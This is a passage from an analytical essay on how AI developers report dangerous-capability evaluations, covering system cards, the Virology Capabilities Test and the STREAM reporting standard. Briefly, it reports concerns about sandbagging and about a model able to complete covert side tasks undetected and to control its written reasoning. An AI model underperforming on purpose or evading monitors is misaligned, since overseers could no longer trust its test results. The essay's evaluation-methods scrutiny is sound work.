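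On 4 June 2026 the website covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper's counts are inconsistent. The abstract gives 101,843 results and ten interviews with practitioners, while the body gives 101,955 results and twelve interviews. An appendix gives both interview counts, but its participant list has twelve entries, so twelve is probably right. The website rebuilds its data daily, which could explain the difference of 112 results, and that difference is too small to affect the findings.

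Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimal reproducibility fields. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic result lacked the plan and the limits.

For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported a result. On average, the developers' reports filled 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the third parties' filled 16.6%. Developers may have published settings that never reached the database, such as a temperature mentioned on page 30 of a system card, whereas third parties may have used software that logs settings automatically. But a reader who has to search a long PDF for each setting is not much better off, and 16.6% is also a poor result.

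Median completeness was 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. Reuel and colleagues conclude that documentation is thin, but the figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Most of the fields come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to compile a description from a benchmark's paper and data repository. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The median falls among the 424 benchmarks without a description, so it mainly reflects how many benchmarks the tool had processed, and a benchmark with an excellent paper could score 11% because nobody had run the tool on it yet.

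Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had scores from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The paper also reports that 7.2% of all pairs with several reporters showed such a difference, but many of those pairs, which numbered about 900, probably had no comparable metric in common. The 51.9% figure is more informative, though it covers only 181 groups and some of the disagreements may be due to the matching errors described above.

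Results that only the developer had reported made up 0.8% of results for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agentic ones. The safety figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the database holds only results that someone contributed or that a program collected from public sources, so it may not include a developer's secret biology test.

### A record for the 48-question test

The format already allows for secret tests. A record has to include the source of its dataset: a web address, a dataset on the platform Hugging Face, or "other", which covers private data. A developer could therefore publish a record for the 48-question test without releasing any of the questions. The record below is for the version with 28 correct answers and uses version 0.2.2 of the format.

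| Part of the record | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer ran the test itself; date and time of the run | Nothing |
| Software | Inspect, with its version number | Any grading code that contains answers |
| Model | Exact snapshot; safeguards active during the run | Nothing |
| Dataset | Name and version of the test; type "other"; 48 questions, none left out | Questions and answer key |
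| Metric | Share of correct answers, from 0 to 1; lower is safer | Nothing |
| Score | 0.583 (28 of 48); standard error 0.071; one run; no refusals | Nothing |
| Settings | Temperature; maximum length; types of tool available | Wording of the prompts |
| Grader | Name and version of the grading model | Its instructions, if they quote answers |
| Companion file | Checksum; 48 rows | The file itself |
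| Additional details | Threshold of 0.60, fixed before the run; registry entry BIO-07 | Nothing |

The format has no named fields for the threshold or the link to the claim, and it has one for the number of questions only if the dataset is on Hugging Face. The threshold, the link and the 48 would therefore all go under additional details. The format requires developers to state whether a lower score is better. The answer is obvious for a test of toxic language, but a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is good for the model's usefulness and bad for safety, so the developer should state which it means.

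An approved reviewer can use the checksum to confirm that the companion file they receive is the one the developer recorded. However, the public database might reject the record because its validator checks that every file a record mentions is present. The developer could leave out the file's location, which is optional, or publish the record on its own website.

This record would pass the reproducibility check because it includes both settings, although no outsider could rerun the test without the questions. The developer could also fill in most of the 28 completeness fields, because the test's goal, limitations and size and the qualifications of the answer key's writers reveal little about the questions. Provenance would show a single report from the developer. Comparability would remain blank until a second organisation ran the test, but a government institute could do that under a confidentiality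 agreement and publish only its score and settings. The public could then compare two independent results without seeing the questions.

Good results on the first two signals would not mean that the test was good. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer may present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation when it measures only the documentation. They withhold grades partly for this reason, and admit that they cannot fully prevent the misreading. The danger is greater for a secret test, because outsiders can't check whether the questions are too easy.

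### Tying a result to the exact code and model

The record names a model snapshot and a version of the test, but names can be wrong or ambiguous. Provenance formats describe more precisely how a result was produced. PROV-O, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium recommended in 2013, treats the history of an object as a network of things, activities and responsible parties. The developer would use it to record which run generated the score, which model snapshot, question file and grading script the run used, and which team carried it out.

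The in-toto format comes from software security, where people worry that someone may tamper with a program between its source code and its release. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the files that went in and came out, each with a hash, a value like the checksum above. For the 48-question test, the inputs would be the model's weights, the testing code and the questions, and the output would be the log. The developer could publish all the hashes, and readers could then tell that the test had changed if the next system card gave a different hash for the question file.

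An approved reviewer could also compute the hashes of the files on the developer's computers and compare them with the signed statement. But a signature proves only who made a statement. A developer could dishonestly sign a list of files it had never run together, or carelessly sign a list with the wrong snapshot.

### What an observation means

Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, an October 2026 proposal for tests of AI agents, argues that a trace records what happened but does not define what it is evidence of. For example, a log that accurately records a malicious instruction from a user shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed. Similarly, two tools may both report "hallucination" even though one checked whether cited figures appear in the source documents and the other used an AI judge to assess whether the answer sounds invented.

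The proposal's Evaluation Intelligence Ontology (EIO) is a set of definitions and rules for getting from evidence to a decision. An evaluator must first choose a precisely defined behaviour, such as acting on an instruction from an untrusted source. Each definition specifies what evidence a claim about that behaviour has to cite. A claim counts as proven only if it meets three conditions:

- Ordinary code or an identified person decided it, rather than an AI model.
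- It cites at least one piece of evidence that can show what the agent itself did, such as a tool call or an exact passage of its answer.
- The test observed the defined behaviour directly, or observed a narrower stand-in for it that recurred in every repeat.

Under these rules, AI judges alone can send a release to a human for review but can't block it, however many of them agree. If an AI model graded the answers in the 48-question test, the result would remain unproven under EIO even with a complete log. This is defensible because there is evidence that such graders give higher scores to models from their own family, but having experts mark every answer is slow and expensive.

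EIO also excludes unresolved cases from a score, which would matter for refusals. If the developer classed refusals as unresolved, the model that declined 20 of the 48 questions would score 100% (28 of 28) instead of 58.3% (28 of 48), and nobody would conclude that the capability was absent.

Each evaluation produces a record that others can check in two ways. A reader who has only the record can check that it is consistent, for instance that the final decision follows from the claims. A reader who also has the underlying evidence can rebuild the record and compare it with the original. In a demonstration, Bousetouane changed a decision from "block" to "pass" in a copy of a record, and both checks caught the change. A developer that withholds a test could publish the record with any sensitive excerpts removed and give the evidence only to an approved reviewer. Even the fuller check does not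 establish that the evidence came from a real run, or that a "proven" claim is true.

The harder problem for a biology test is writing the definition. EIO is designed for the conduct of agents, and an expert would still have to supply the warrant by deciding which observations show that a model can give expert-level help in a laboratory. The proposal is also new and comes from an interested party. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains both EIO and the testing software used in its worked examples. An independent implementation is still a future step for the project.

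## Biological and chemical weapons claims in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card

A claim about weapons in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 depends on a decision about which observations would show expert-level ability. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capabilities into two levels, which it had explained three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (These are the same model, but Fable is for general use and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.) A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

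The CB-2 half of this claim needs more evidence than the CB-1 half. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, its users have put up with some unnecessary safeguards, but if it is wrong about CB-2, only the safeguards would prevent a well-resourced team from getting help with a new weapon. The CB-2 half is also a claim of inability, and some of the Frontier Model Forum's experts thought such claims called for more openness than usual.

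Anthropic separates capability from safeguards more clearly than OpenAI did for GPT-5. The summary's claim that Opus 5.5 improved in long conversations about biological weapons could still be misread. This result describes how the model responds to users and doesn't measure what it could do for someone who got around its training.

### An argument by comparison

Anthropic gives two reasons for the CB-2 finding in the card's executive summary. Across the company's "evaluation portfolio", Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also failed to improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This reasoning rests on the assumption that a model similar to Mythos 5.1 will also fall below CB-2.

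This is a reasonable way to argue when a company releases a new model every few weeks, but any doubt about the earlier model carries over to the later one. Anthropic held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The comparison also means little unless readers know how far Mythos 5.1 was from the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that CB-2 began at 60 points on some scale and Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher than Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 would be below the threshold at 50 if Mythos 5.1 had scored 45, but over it at 62 if Mythos 5.1 had scored 57.

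The second reason partly makes up for this. If each weakness is enough to disqualify a model, any one that remains would disqualify Opus 5.5, even though it may no longer have some of the others. The word "disqualifying" suggests this reading. But if Anthropic meant that the weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 in combination, a reader needs to know which ones Opus 5.5 no longer has.

Anthropic had made the same argument in July in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which compared that model with Mythos 5 and reached the same pair of findings. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought the logic made sense. He could also see from Anthropic's index that Opus 5 (162.1) and Fable 5 (161) were close in general capability. But he noticed that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asked why Fable 5 needed stronger biology classifiers (programs that detect and block risky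 requests) if Opus 5 did not.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and over-engineered tasks because it misjudged their scope. These sound like habits that better prompts or tools might reduce. If so, the finding depends heavily on elicitation, and a reader would want to know how hard the testers tried to correct the habits before counting them as limits on the model.

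By September Anthropic had changed its approach to safeguards and released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 therefore have the same two labels but different safeguards. Anthropic must be making finer distinctions than the labels express, and a reader would need to see those distinctions as part of the interpretation.

The threshold may also have changed between the two cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The update may have changed only the wording. If it changed the substance, "not CB-2" means something different in September than it did in July, so anyone comparing the two cards needs both versions of the threshold.

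### Following the claim down

The table follows the CB-2 claim through the executive summaries of the two September cards and gives the pages where the Mythos 5.1 card discusses it further. The last row lists evidence that a reader might mistakenly count toward the claim.

| Evidence | Who ran it | Baseline or standard | Result | Step at which the summary's trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 across the whole portfolio | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Differed only modestly | Interpretation |
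| Opus 5.5 on the disqualifying weaknesses | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | No improvement on several | Interpretation |
| Mythos 5.1 in human-run tests, biological and chemical | Not stated in the summary | Rare expert talent | Short of CB-2 overall, with some uncertainty | Interpretation; results start on page 19 |
| Mythos 5.1 in two automated biology tests for CB-2 | Not stated in the summary | Rare expert talent | As above | Interpretation; results start on page 25 |
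| Opus 5.5 in outside tests of AI research ability | METR | Anthropic's pace of AI research | No bearing on weapons | Never reaches this claim |

In the summary's paragraph on chemical and biological risks, Anthropic does not give the number of questions, a score or a numerical threshold, and does not mention withheld material. A summary has to leave things out, but a reader who stops there has only the top two steps of the evidence chain, and the second step consists of comparisons between things that are set out elsewhere.

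The chemical and biological part of the Mythos 5.1 card takes up about 16 of more than 200 pages. The two automated tests for CB-2 concern RNA sequence design and predictions about AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. These tests take up about eight pages, and the human-run tests about two. Going by the headings, the automated tests are all biological, and chemistry appears only among the human-run ones. If so, the chemical half of the claim is supported by a narrower range of tests than the biological half. Khuu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the GPT-5 card.

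Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card in-house. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as outside evaluators of the newer model, but the sentence naming them does not specify who tested what. METR (2026) reports that it studied whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so, and that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's summary describes external testing as consistent with its finding on AI research, but the paragraph on weapons has no such statement.

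METR's statement is still a good model for what a biology tester could publish. METR discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks for its capability testing. It also says that it drafted the summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. Publishing the same facts about a secret biology test would not reveal any questions, and it would help readers judge how much an outside tester had seen and how freely it could write about it.

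The version of the model tested is easier to establish, though not entirely clear. The results in the Mythos 5.1 card come from the final snapshots unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, so the tested model should differ little from the released one. However, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the summary as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, and in the section on evaluations as having "no safeguards". The first description may refer to the product that vetted users receive and the second to what the testers used. There is also a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Which version the testers had matters for any claim that the model cannot do something, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

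Around page 200 of the card, Anthropic reports results for ordinary life-science work that bear indirectly on the claim. It says that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner benchmarks, including protein design and organic chemistry. This doesn't contradict the CB-2 finding, since a model can excel at set tasks and still be unable to replace an expert through a long project. But anyone weighing the finding should consider both sets of results, and a one-line trace link would connect them.

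The other part concerns sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The CB-2 finding relies on weaknesses in the model's performance, so it holds only if the model was trying. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. It also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The card discusses possible sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests on page 131, about a hundred pages after the results that sandbagging could undermine.

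### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers can withhold every question in a test and still tell readers a good deal about it. SecureBio and others did this with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), publishing a paper in April 2025 that introduced the test and described how they made it. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to its 322 questions. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeoverBench, a website that relates benchmarks to AI takeover scenarios, adds in *Biological weapons development* that the test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through web searches, and that experts peer-reviewed the questions. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

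The paper also has a human baseline. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists. This comparison is much more informative than a claim that a model has reached "expert level", because readers know who the experts were and what help they had.

Specialists' answers match the answer key only about a fifth of the time, so the questions may be very hard, or some of the answers in the key may be wrong. The expert review is a reason to favour the first explanation, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing the questions.

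Developers can obtain the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), although the public cannot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which TakeoverBench quotes, described the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". TakeoverBench chose VCT because a test that several developers use is closer to a common standard than one developer's private benchmark. A reader who finds results from the same test in two system cards can compare the models without seeing the questions, provided both developers ran it the same way.

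Developers don't always test models on the same questions. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, which seems a small advance on o3's 43.8%, though the entry had not been updated for four months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a full benchmark of 279 questions, compared with 322 in the original paper. Beam answered only the 107 that do not require images. The experts averaged 21.1% on those, so the human baseline is different too.

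The smaller set also widens the 95% interval. A score of 48% would have a margin of about 5.5 percentage points on 322 questions and about 9.5 points on 107. Beam's developers say their results apply only to the text-only subset. In the same passage, they place Beam among the highest-performing models on the knowledge VCT measures. A reader can check that ranking only if the other models answered the same 107 questions.

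Anthropic does not mention VCT in its September summary, so it is unclear from the summary whether Opus 5.5 took the test. VCT is also missing from the table of contents of the Mythos 5.1 card, although the contents list the two automated tests for CB-2. Anthropic was still reporting some virology results in July, when Mowshowitz compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

VCT would add little support for the CB-2 claim in any case. A test can rule out a capability only while models score below the threshold, and o3 had nearly doubled the experts' average by the spring of 2025. A high score can support the CB-1 label but can't show which CB-2 capabilities a model lacks. Anthropic faced a similar problem elsewhere in the Mythos 5.1 card, with a test of covert influence campaigns. A version with reduced safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation.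 Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning models had reached the top of its useful range.

To argue that a model falls short of CB-2, Anthropic needs tests that its best models still fail. Such tests are likely to be new, and a new in-house test has few earlier scores and no published results from other developers. The RNA test seems to date only from May 2026, when Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.8. As models improve, the claims that most need checking will therefore tend to rest on the tests that outsiders know least about. Publishing a method paper for each new test, as VCT's creators did, would partly make up for this.

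### Google's 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind, by contrast, says that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its model cards summarise them. For Gemini 4 Argon, Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety and security report. This arrangement could work well for tracing claims if the model card cited the relevant part of the safety report for each claim.

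The nearest equivalent to Anthropic's claim concerns CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Uplift Level 1. This is a capability threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocols for severe risks. In the report's summary, Google writes that it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching this level for biological information.

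Google hedged this statement twice, with "cannot rule out" and "approaching", so it does not commit to saying that the model has the capability or has reached the level. Adding safeguards on that basis, as Google did, is cautious. But the statement is a weaker claim to trace than Anthropic's, because very different results would fit it. A model could be "approaching" the threshold if it was just under it, or if it had improved a lot but was still well short. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities could turn out to be false, which gives a critic something to test.

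Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards on his blog, found the Argon report frustrating because he often came across scores and results where he "had no way to tell what they meant". He was writing about the whole report, so this does not show that the biology scores in particular are unreadable. But few readers of such a report will have more practice, and if he could not interpret many of the scores, the report's length did little to help readers understand them.

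He also accused Google of choosing between two earlier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon won every comparison. He called the table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. Google's statement in the model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" did not reassure him. These complaints suggest that he had plenty of scores but too few clear thresholds and consistent comparisons to connect them to claims. The STREAM criteria require many of these.

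Some of the report's length also went to other subjects. Google added three assessments, on the automation of its own AI research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' alignment, explaining that capabilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks responsibly required more transparency. These additions are useful but don't help anyone trace a claim about biology. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card is about as long as the Argon report, so length doesn't explain much of the difference between the two companies.

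Mowshowitz sees developers everywhere moving toward holistic assessments, in which a company runs various tests and then judges the results as a whole. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. The practical decisions of the three main developers have seemed reasonable to him so far, though none of them will commit to anything.

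Anthropic bases its judgement on a "portfolio" of results considered together. This is reasonable, because expert ability is too complicated for a single cut-off. But readers can't check a holistic judgement by looking up a score, so they need to know which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic partly provides this by tying the CB-2 finding to particular weaknesses in the model. If a later model overcomes all of them and Anthropic still places it below CB-2, readers can ask for the new reason.

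### Anthropic's advice and the latest cards

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building better safety evaluations. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) quotes its view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic warned that small design choices, such as how a test arranges its answer options, can change a result. It asked developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Its three priorities were to define what a test should measure before running it, check AI graders against human experts, and report uncertainty.

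The advice came out seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, but comparing them is still fair because Anthropic was describing good practice, not a new rule. The card does fairly well on the first priority. Anthropic may have identified the disqualifying weaknesses only while testing Mythos 5.1, which would mean it set that standard after the fact. But it already knew about these weaknesses before testing Opus 5.5, so it could not have picked them to suit the new model's results.

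A clearer shortcoming, at least in the summary, is that Anthropic gives no margin of error for the biological and chemical comparison. It writes there that the model's election integrity results were slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error", and readers have more reason to want a margin for the biological and chemical results. A full list of settings would be out of place in a summary, but a range would fit in the sentence that uses the word "modestly".

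Differences in the tools available to each model could also distort the comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic disclosed in November that, after its own safety incidents, it had paused many evaluations that give models internet access. If one model could search the web during a biology test and its successor could not, the successor might look weaker than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened with Opus 5.5, but a published record of the tools available in each run would rule it out.

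Outsiders need approval to reproduce the result of a withheld test, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much testing still takes place inside the companies. Documenting the configuration of a dangerous-biology test therefore mainly helps the developer's staff and any outsiders they admit.

The newest cards show only modest changes. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November, two days before the company published its advice. The section numbers in his review match those of the Mythos 5.1 card, with biological threats in section 2.2 and METR's capability findings in section 2.3.6, which was in the autonomy part of the earlier card. Anthropic appears to have kept its outline, and METR's work is again outside the biology section.

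The *Beam Model Technical Report* departs further from the usual pattern by including a passage headed "Interpretation and Limitations" after its descriptions of VCT and a related test on human pathogens. The developers explain there that VCT measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not whether a model could help someone carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Readers therefore find the limits of what the result warrants alongside the result itself, and the developers did not have to disclose any questions to explain those limits.

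## STREAM, a reporting standard that allows for withheld details

Beam's developers printed the limits of a result next to the result. Most developers decide for themselves whether to do that, and STREAM (the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is meant to give them a common list of what to report. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1, which covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, in August 2025. They started from a checklist that their co-author Luca Righetti wrote in 2024 for analysing developers' test reports. Three lead authors each extended it separately and merged their drafts, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies commented on the merged draft.

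Developers can use the list when writing a system card, and outsiders can use it to grade one. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers |
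| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; safeguards; prompts, tools and settings |
| Model performance | 3 | Score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the humans took the test, or a reason for having none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; likely progress; time for review; disagreements |

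Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. Three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if a model does. Three apply only if there is a human baseline and two only if there isn't. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has 20 applicable criteria, and an open-ended one has 23.

Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit. A report scores 0.5 on a criterion if it contains everything in the minimum, and 1 if it also contains all or most of the longer list. If it omits any item in the minimum, it scores 0, even if it contains the whole longer list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion in full.

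### From the threat to the conclusion

The threat model has to name the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the AI capability that would help. One of the paper's sample passages describes a small group of novices with about $15,000. Readers need the threat model to judge the warrant, because a test of textbook knowledge could be relevant to novices but not to experts.

STREAM requires the developer to report the threshold score, why it chose that score and when. In the sample passage, the developer registered its 60% threshold with an outside party before the run. But a threshold can apply to more than one score. In another sample passage, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software around it, higher limits and the best of five answers. A 60% threshold would rule the capability out on the first score but not on the second. Under STREAM, the developer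 would have to report the variations and confirm whether the report includes the highest score. It would not have to fix in advance which score counts, though a careful developer would register that choice along with the threshold.

The criterion on uncertainty has a similar gap. The developer must give a suitable measure, the confidence level if it is an interval, and the number of runs, but it may choose the measure. The sample passage gives 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That margin of about 5 points matches the spread between runs given elsewhere in the paper, so it seems to cover only how much the score would vary if the model took the same questions again. The score would vary more with a different set of questions. For a test of 48 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points, which more runs on the same questions would not remove. The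 difference also matters in real reports. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, gives its score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The 0.3 presumably reflects at least ten runs on the same 322 questions, while the margin from the choice of questions is about 5.5 points.

Human baselines need almost as much documentation as the model's score. The developer must report the participants' qualifications, time, resources and incentives, along with any differences between the human test and the AI test. On one of its expert-level tests, SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 version outperformed every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Without that detail, readers would think that one expert could still beat the model.

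A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison, such as earlier models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing against earlier models can cause "ratcheting", in which each model looks acceptable next to an increasingly capable predecessor. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 carries this risk, although the list of disqualifying weaknesses reduces it.

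The last group of criteria covers how the developer got from the results to its conclusion. The developer has to explain which tests influenced its judgement most, and which results would have led it to a higher risk level. In the sample answer, at least three of five conditions must be met for a higher level, and the developer had shared the conditions with the British and American AI institutes beforehand. This criterion would be especially useful for holistic assessments like Anthropic's. The developer also has to report how long its safety team had to consider the results and any notable uncertainties or disagreements. In the sample, three of the eight core members of the safety team disagreed with the interpretation of the risk.

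### The rule for hazardous details

A developer can leave out a hazardous detail and still get full marks for the criterion. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer omits the detail from the public report.
2. It gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute.
3. It states in the report that it has shared this specific detail with that party.
4. It includes a third-party statement about the detail, which STREAM calls an attestation.

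McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect hazards, but a developer may use the withholding procedure for any detail it reasonably believes it should not publish. They also don't want developers to have to reveal proprietary methods, so developers can use the procedure for trade secrets too. A reader may still not learn why a developer withheld a detail.

The third step is the one that creates a trace link. If a developer writes only that it "shared its evaluations" with an institute, readers don't know whether the institute saw the answer key, the transcripts or just the final score.

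The fourth step needs more detail than the paper gives. STREAM does not say what the statement should contain, and its three-page reporting template has no space for one. In a footnote, it asks only that the developer share methods of bypassing safeguards with at least one third party. Its sample conclusion also relies partly on 12 withheld threat scenarios. The fictional developer reports that six government experts confirmed its risk category, but the sample includes no statement from the experts themselves.

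A reader learns very little from the fact that an outside group had access to a model. In the o3 system card, from April 2025, OpenAI reported that it had given the American and British institutes early access to test biological capabilities, among others. The section on outside assessments summarises what METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs found, but for the two institutes it records only the access and the subjects they were to test. STREAM came out four months later, so OpenAI had no such rule to follow, but a reader still could not use the institutes' involvement as evidence that o3 was below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry.

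SecureBio's published rules for its own assessments would make a good basis for a statement. They follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. SecureBio discloses which configurations of the model it could test, for how long, and whether the developer paid. A developer may ask it to redact confidential business information but not to hide a bad result. If SecureBio redacts anything, it also says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions, which is probably the most valuable disclosure for a reader who can't see the redacted details.

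### Sample questions with words removed

The developer can remove the dangerous parts of the sample question as long as the rest still shows how complex the task is. The example in McCaslin and colleagues has an item identifier, BAM-23, and a marker at each removal. The two longest removals are approximately 600 and 450 words. According to a note, the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and its level of technical detail is typical of the test.

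The form is informative even without the withheld details. More than 1,000 words are missing from the answer, so it must be a long procedure, and the model cannot have scored well on this item by picking an option or recalling a name. The identifier allows an approved reviewer to find the full version and readers to check whether the developer uses the same item in its next card. The percentile makes it harder for the developer to present the most impressive question as an average one.

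None of this shows that the answer is right. The developer also chooses the sample item and supplies the percentile itself. A third party could choose the item at random, which would take very little effort and remove suspicion about the developer's choice.

### An invented paragraph, before and after

Suppose the developer of the 48-question test writes this in its system card:

> We tested the released model on our laboratory troubleshooting test, which has 48 questions. It scored below our threshold, which is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level ability. All standard safeguards were active. For security reasons, we cannot give further details.

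Many readers would find this acceptable, but it gets full marks on only one of the five criteria below.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that rule the capability in or out | 0.5 | The developer treats a low score as strong evidence, but gives no threshold, reason or date |
| Sample question | 0 | There is none, even in redacted form |
| Number of questions | 1 | The developer gives the number, and would need to add more only if the 48 came from a longer test |
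| Safeguards | 0 | There is no list of safeguards and no mention of attempts to get round them |
| Uncertainty | 0 | There is no interval or number of runs |

The total is 1.5 out of 5. The appeal to security earns nothing, because the developer does not claim that anyone outside has seen the missing details. This version would get full marks on all five:

> We tested the released model on all 48 questions of our laboratory troubleshooting test. Before the run, we told the national AI institute that we would treat a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. In one run it scored 58.3% (28 of 48), with a 95% interval for the choice of questions of 44% to 72%. We conclude that the model lacks this ability. The model's two safeguards are training to refuse dangerous requests and a filter on its answers. We switched off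 the filter for this test. Two staff members spent 40 hours developing prompts to overcome refusals, and with these prompts the model refused no questions. Sample item LT-31 reads: "A researcher carries out [11 words removed] and observes [7 words removed]. Name the most likely mistake and one way to confirm it." The sample answer reads: "The likely mistake is [9 words removed]. To confirm it, [23 words removed]." The item is typical of the test in difficulty (52nd percentile) and relevance to the threat. We gave the institute the questions, answer key, transcripts and prompts. It states: "Two of our biologists read all of this material over five days, without payment. The sample item is typical. One answer in the key is debatable, and accepting the model's alternative would raise its score to 29 out of 48. The removed words do not affect this judgement."

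The developer has not released any complete question or any method of overcoming refusals. Apart from the sample and the institute's statement, nearly all the new text consists of facts the developer would already have if it had run the test properly.

The better version also makes the developer's conclusion look weaker, because the interval extends well above 60% and one debatable answer would put the model over the threshold. The paragraph still gets 5 out of 5 because STREAM grades only the reporting, and it warns against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. Only the better version gives readers the facts to reject the developer's conclusion.

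### One name, two tests

In OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, o3 could not guess from a list of options or eliminate wrong ones, as it could have in the multiple-choice original by the research organisation FutureHouse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model scored 65% on the original, while a newer one would score 70% on the original but only 50% on the open-ended version. If the newer model's card gave only "ProtocolQA: 50%", readers would think it was less capable than the older model when it was more capable. For a dangerous capability, that mistake is falsely reassuring. Human scores and thresholds from the multiple-choice version would also no longer apply.

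Under one STREAM criterion, a developer that changes an outside designer's method has to acknowledge the change and briefly justify it. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI explained its change to ProtocolQA very clearly, so readers of the card could trace the score to the right test.

In the same card, OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The models may have tied on the easier version only because they had reached its ceiling. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so a diligent author could have missed the problem. OpenAI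 also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one.

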